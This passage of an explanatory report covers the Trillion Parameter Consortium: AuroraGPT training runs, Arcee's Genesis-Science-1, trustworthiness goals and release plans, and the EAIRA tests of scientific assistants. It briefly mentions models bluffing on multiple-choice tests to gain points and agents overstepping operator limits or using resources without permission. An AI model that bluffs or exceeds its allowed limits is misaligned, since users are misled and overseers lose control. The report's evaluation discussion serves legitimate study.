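| 2 billion | 256 | 7.77 trillion | complete |
| 2 billion | 256 | 4.67 trillion | complete |
| 20 billion | 512 | 605 billion | 13% done |
| 20 billion | 256 | 159 billion | 3% done |
| 80 billion | 512 | almost none | failed at step 14 |

On ARC-Easy, a test of school-level science questions, the larger 20-billion-parameter run scored about 69% after 440 billion tokens, already ahead of both smaller models. The model was clearly learning, but these questions are much simpler than the work of a research assistant.

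The 80-billion-parameter run failed because numbers grew too large for the 16-bit format that the training software used. Foreman tried three optimisers (the methods that adjust the parameters), and all three broke down within 14 steps. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes another fault that was harder to spot, in a run where the usual measure of error looked reasonable while the ARC-Easy score stayed at chance level for more than 17,000 steps. The software was rounding away every update to some of the parameters, because the updates were nearly 500 times smaller than the smallest change it could store. The kickoff organisers had wanted tests on checkpoints throughout training, which can reveal faults that the usual measure of error misses.

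Each of these runs used less than 5% of Aurora, whereas the kickoff example was based on using all of it. One reason, according to Foreman and colleagues, is that a major programme that awards time on the machine expects jobs to use at least a fifth of it, about 2,000 nodes. Spreading a small model over that many processors makes training unstable. The programme's rules suit large simulations much better than a training run that lasts for weeks.

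AuroraGPT benefited, at least indirectly, from other TPC members. Its most extensively trained 2-billion-parameter model used data from the Allen Institute for AI and NVIDIA, both founding partners. But these datasets were public, so Argonne could have used them without any consortium. The team's list of sources also includes no gene records or other structured data of the kind planned in 2023.

Intel's own researchers built a larger model, though they didn't train it more extensively. Vooturi and colleagues trained a sparse 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, and it scored 75% on ARC-Easy, about a point below a similar model from the Allen Institute. They trained their 220-billion-parameter model on only 100 billion tokens because they mainly wanted to show that the method worked at that size. The method kept about 90% of its efficiency when scaled to 1,024 nodes.

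On its web page about the consortium, Argonne does not name a single model that came out of TPC.

### Genesis-Science-1

Meanwhile, a trillion parameters was no longer the frontier. China's Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, a sparse trillion-parameter model, in July 2025, and its later Kimi K3 reportedly has about three trillion. Smaller companies were also building large models at modest cost. Arcee AI, an American start-up, made a sparse 400-billion-parameter model for about $20 million, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026).

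DOE chose Arcee to build the kind of model that TPC's founders had imagined. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), published on 22 July, announced a "trillion-parameter-class" language model for science, with open weights and a release planned for later that year. The model doesn't appear to have come out by early December. Arcee handles the computing, training and release, while DOE scientists help choose the problems, provide data and judge the results. The model is meant to repair old code, run simulations and recover from failed attempts, with people approving decisions about safety and publication.

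Genesis-Science-1 is part of the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme that began by executive order in November 2025 and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The programme has its own consortium for models, ModCon. In an April 2026 presentation, ModCon (2026) described tasks much like TPC's: preparing data, sharing good practice and bringing together partners from industry, universities and other countries. In August, the Department of Energy (2026) invited outside organisations to contribute data, models and expertise to Genesis-Science-1 and its successors.

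This arrangement fits the stronger half of the founders' argument. Many institutions can contribute data and expert judgement, but one company does the training. The arrangement also has money and a contract-like division of work, which TPC's voluntary coordination lacked.

TPC has no visible part in the project. Arcee and DOE do not mention TPC in their announcements, and Arcee is not on its rosters. Some people from TPC may well be involved, since 14 of DOE's 17 laboratories are members and Argonne hosts the website where contributors apply.

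## What the founders meant by trustworthy AI, and who was to see to it

Argonne put the words "trustworthy and reliable" in the headline of the release that announced the Trillion Parameter Consortium, but did not define them. It came closest in the text, which Brookhaven National Laboratory reprinted, by saying that members would work on ways to evaluate models for "bias, trustworthiness, and goal alignment". The organisers had been more specific at the kickoff that summer, when they listed seven goals for the models on a slide headed "Responsible AI for Scientific Use".

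The founders did not say how to test for these goals. The second column below gives a plausible test for each one, and the third separates scientific reliability from the prevention of misuse.

| Goal | What a test could measure | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human values and operating constraints | How often the model oversteps its operator's limits or helps with a harmful request | Misuse |
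| Compliance with the laws of physics and logic | The share of answers that break a conservation law or contain an invalid step | Reliability |
| Reproducible behaviour | How much the answers vary when someone repeats the same question | Reliability |
| Robustness to noise and new conditions | The loss of accuracy after someone rewords a question or adds errors to the data | Reliability |
| Privacy and resistance to manipulation | How often an attacker can extract restricted information | Misuse |
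| Compliance with regulation and policy | The number of breaches of a named set of rules | Depends on the rules |
| Explaining its reasoning | Whether the stated reasons support the conclusion, and whether the model really used them | Reliability |

Most of the list is about reliability. But reliability and safety can conflict. A model that accurately predicts the properties of explosives is more useful to both scientists and bomb-makers. The organisers were aware of misuse, and their slide on the risks of widespread use links to a June 2023 paper on whether chatbots make dangerous biotechnology easier to obtain.

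The organisers used "bias" partly in an unusual sense. They worried that a model might lean towards one discipline and approach every problem as a physicist or a biologist would, and they wanted a forum to work on this. They used "alignment" to mean both following human values and, more modestly, being good at the tasks people want done.

Some partners had their own priorities. Varshney stressed governance and cybersecurity in the University of Illinois reprint of the release, and Oak Ridge stressed energy efficiency in the statement that Ballard published. Energy efficiency matters to a laboratory that runs an exascale supercomputer, but it doesn't affect whether a model's answers are right.

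By 2024 the wording had become vaguer. The slides that Catlett supplied for Martin list TPC's operating principles as transparency, fairness and "ethical AI practices", which would be hard to turn into a test.

### The plan for releasing models

At the kickoff, the organisers proposed assessing every model before its general release. They also proposed a policy on "non-consumptive" use of data, which usually means that computers may analyse a text but nobody may read or redistribute it. They suggested using AI rather than people to filter content, presumably to spare workers from reading disturbing material.

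The most important proposal was a formal release protocol for all models associated with TPC. The organisers wrote that governments were preparing to regulate AI and that people would expect TPC to have an "exemplar" process.

Such a protocol matters more for open models than for most commercial ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add a filter when something goes wrong. Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and retrain it to remove the safeguards, so the assessment before release is the last real chance to stop a dangerous model. The organisers recognised part of this problem when they noted that "upstream" versions of a model, from before the final stages of training, might not be safe to release.

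They also described raw models as "not safe". They planned to make them safer by fine-tuning them on scientific tasks and then using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Much of the models' safety therefore depended on the least developed part of the plan. Because human reviewers would be a bottleneck, the organisers hoped that public models might eventually criticise TPC's own models at scale.

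There is no evidence that TPC ever adopted a release protocol or any of the other policies. Its Slack workspace had channels for safety, ethics and policy in 2024, but its 2025 conference programme and Argonne's later descriptions don't mention a protocol. One may exist as an internal document, or TPC may never have needed one, because no model seems to have come out under its name.

### Who runs TPC, and what it can enforce

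The founding release does not specify a legal form for TPC or place any binding duty on its partners. By March 2025, according to BigDATAwire, the consortium had more structure. It was headed by an executive committee of Stevens, Matsuoka and Valero, representing Argonne, RIKEN and the Barcelona centre, which shaped high-level policy and oversaw membership. TPC now called these three institutions its founding organisations, although they had been ordinary entries in the release's alphabetical list of 59.

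A planning and strategy team organises events and suggests new working groups, and a technical steering group sets goals for those groups and checks their progress. Initial leadership terms last about 12 to 18 months. None of these bodies is explicitly responsible for safety, so a release protocol would presumably fall to the executive committee.

TPC's legal status is still unclear. BigDATAwire called it an independent organisation, and TPC's 2025 conference programme describes it as non-profit and vendor-neutral, but neither says whether or where it is registered. Bernhardt's slides from May 2026 list Academic, Corporate, Platinum and Foundation categories under "Join TPC". "Platinum" sounds like a paid tier, though the slides give no prices.

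Argonne's web page about the consortium includes in TPC's vision "ensuring" that models meet high standards of trustworthiness and goal alignment. TPC can't ensure this, because it is a voluntary consortium and can't stop members from releasing their models. Argonne decides what happens to AuroraGPT, and Microsoft and NVIDIA decide what happens to their own models. TPC can decide whom to admit, what to put on a conference programme and which models may carry its name, so a member that released a model after it failed a TPC assessment would lose little except the use of that name.

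A voluntary body can agree on tests. If most scientific laboratories published results on the same tests, a laboratory that skipped them would at least have to explain why. Testing is also where TPC's members have accomplished the most.

### How members tested scientific assistants

In 2024 TPC had a working group on "Skills, Safety, and Trust Evaluation", led by Franck Cappello of Argonne, Bo Li of the University of Chicago and Javier Aula-Blasco of the Barcelona centre. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), the most substantial work connected with the group, describes a method for testing AI models as research assistants.

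EAIRA is not formally a TPC product. Researchers developed it at Argonne within AuroraGPT, with internal research funding from Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, and TPC does not appear in the acknowledgements. Its link to TPC is through Cappello, who presented it at the consortium's 2025 conference and taught from it at the next one.

The method has four parts, from quick knowledge tests to observing real research. The scores below are for 2024 models and are long out of date, but the designs are still interesting.

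The team held hackathons with 140 experts to build a set of multiple-choice questions across five sciences. People wrote 720 questions and language models wrote 260. Reviewers had assessed 317 of them and accepted 254, or 80%. Cappello and colleagues cite an acceptance rate of about 25% as a sign of how hard it is to write good questions, but that rate counts all 980 questions, most of which nobody had reviewed. More worryingly, when a question had several reviewers, they agreed on whether to accept it only 61% of the time. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters answered 26% of the accepted questions correctly, where guessing would give 20%, though some of that difficulty may come from flawed questions.

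SciCode has 80 research-level programming problems, divided into 338 steps. The best models solved only 7.7% of the full problems, because one wrong step spoils the whole solution. In another test, seven experts graded GPT-4o's answers about atomic layer deposition, a way of growing very thin films. The answers averaged 3.7 out of 5 for quality, but the experts found at least five cases of invented information.

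In lab-style experiments, an expert tries to solve a real research problem with several models and grades each reply. One task was to rediscover a recently published way of saving checkpoints without slowing training. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key idea, and OpenAI's newer o1-preview needed one. The search-based assistant Perplexity also did well, but it had found the published paper online. These experiments are realistic but slow, taking two researchers five to six hours per task.

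In a field-style experiment on 1 November 2024, Argonne collected 180 conversations in which its researchers used o1-preview on problems of their own. Afterwards, 51% compared the model to a PhD student or postdoc, but only 21% found its solutions notably novel. These figures reflect impressions and don't measure whether the answers were right. The team also had a Llama model score 125 of the conversations. It rated o1-preview as weak at judging evidence critically and designing experiments, though the team warned that people still needed to validate those scores.

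The team tested some of the kickoff goals more directly. To test robustness, they replaced the text notation for a molecule with an equivalent one, a change that would not alter a chemist's prediction. GPT-4's predictions of chemical properties got worse on most datasets. They also ran a standard set of trust tests on two Llama 2 chat models, which scored 97 and 99 out of 100 on privacy but 41 and 54 on machine ethics.

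Their test for misuse, ChemRisk, came from work with Livermore. It covers knowledge related to explosives, such as predicting a molecule's density and working out how to make it. On a small part of the test, GPT-4o and o1 both scored 100% on understanding chemical notation and 60% on synthesis. On molecular design, o1 scored 100% and GPT-4o 40%. All the scores are multiples of 20%, so each category may have had as few as five questions.

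A high score on ChemRisk indicates knowledge that is useful to chemists but also a security concern. The test doesn't measure whether a model would refuse to help someone dangerous. It can identify models that need safeguards, but a release protocol would also have to test whether those safeguards work.

At the 2026 conference, Cappello, Getty and colleagues (2026) explained a further problem with multiple-choice tests in *Evaluation of AI Model Scientific Skills*. If a wrong answer loses no points, a model that always guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure. With five options, a blind guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer would remove the advantage. Without a penalty like this, developers who compete on these tests have a reason to train models to bluff, which would make them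 worse research assistants.

### From giant models to agents

TPC's meetings show how its members' interests changed. In Barcelona in June 2024, the eight working groups covered subjects such as model design, training data, hardware and health care. Organisers also planned smaller hands-on sessions, starting with a hackathon at Argonne that October. A year later, much of the discussion was about AI agents, which plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools such as programs, databases or laboratory robots.

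The first large conference, TPC25, took place in San Jose, California, from 28 to 31 July 2025. AIwire counted over 130 people at the first morning's plenary. The opening plenary session had agents in its title, according to the Trillion Parameter Consortium's *Sessions* (2025). There was also a panel on agents, whose organisers admitted that the field had no shared definition of the term. The evaluation group had dropped "Safety" from its name to become "Model Skills, Reasoning, and Trust Evaluation", but one of its four sessions was still on uncertainty and safety. Bo Li gave a keynote on risk assessment and guardrails for agents. In another plenary, Ricardo Baeza-Yates of the Barcelona centre was to discuss examples of irresponsible AI, including the indiscriminate use of computing resources, for which he cited large language models.

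Agents make the founders' idea of trustworthiness harder to achieve. A scientist can check a single answer before using it, but an agent may act on its own mistakes. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, an agent will finish a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time. Agents also give a concrete meaning to "operating constraints", a vague phrase in 2023, because testers can check whether an agent used a file, an instrument or a budget without permission.

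TPC was still considering a large model. The consortium's *TPC Breakout Descriptions* (2025), prepared for a meeting in Chicago that September, set out six possible joint initiatives to develop at quarterly hackathons from January 2026. One was an open "frontier-scale" model that would use partners' data and computers. Another was a wider AI system for science that would start with the best closed commercial models and "eventually" include the open one. A third was an open set of tests for scientific skills, agents, safety and security. Of the six, this was the closest to the assessment process proposed at the kickoff.

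The second conference, TPC26, met in Baltimore from 31 May to 3 June 2026. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) listed 34 contributions by its staff, 11 of them with "agent" or "agentic" in the title. Only two mention trillion-parameter AI or computing. One of those is about the workforce, and the other is Foster's talk "Scaling from Parameters to Processes", on why agents matter. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility described two tutorials by its colleagues. One was on evaluating models' reasoning and the other on building agents, so neither was about pretraining.

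The programme also included sessions on safety. Catlett was to lead an informal discussion of "Safety and Alignment in Agentic Systems" on 2 June, and at the same hour another Argonne speaker was due to argue for new safety measures for language models in science. The next day Arvind Ramanathan, a computational biologist at Argonne, was to lead a discussion of biological foundation models, agents and biosecurity. The kickoff organisers had also worried about biotechnology, but they had hardly discussed the risk from agents, which might help to carry out an experiment as well as describe it. The schedule gives only titles, so it does not show that members agreed on any safeguards.

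A smaller meeting kept to the original subject. TPC was due to hold its third workshop at ISC, a supercomputing conference in Hamburg, on 26 June 2026. ISC (2026) described the workshop's focus as what supercomputers need to run trillion-parameter training reliably. *Call for Submissions* (Emani, 2026) invited papers on training frontier-scale models and on "transparency, reproducibility and responsible practice".
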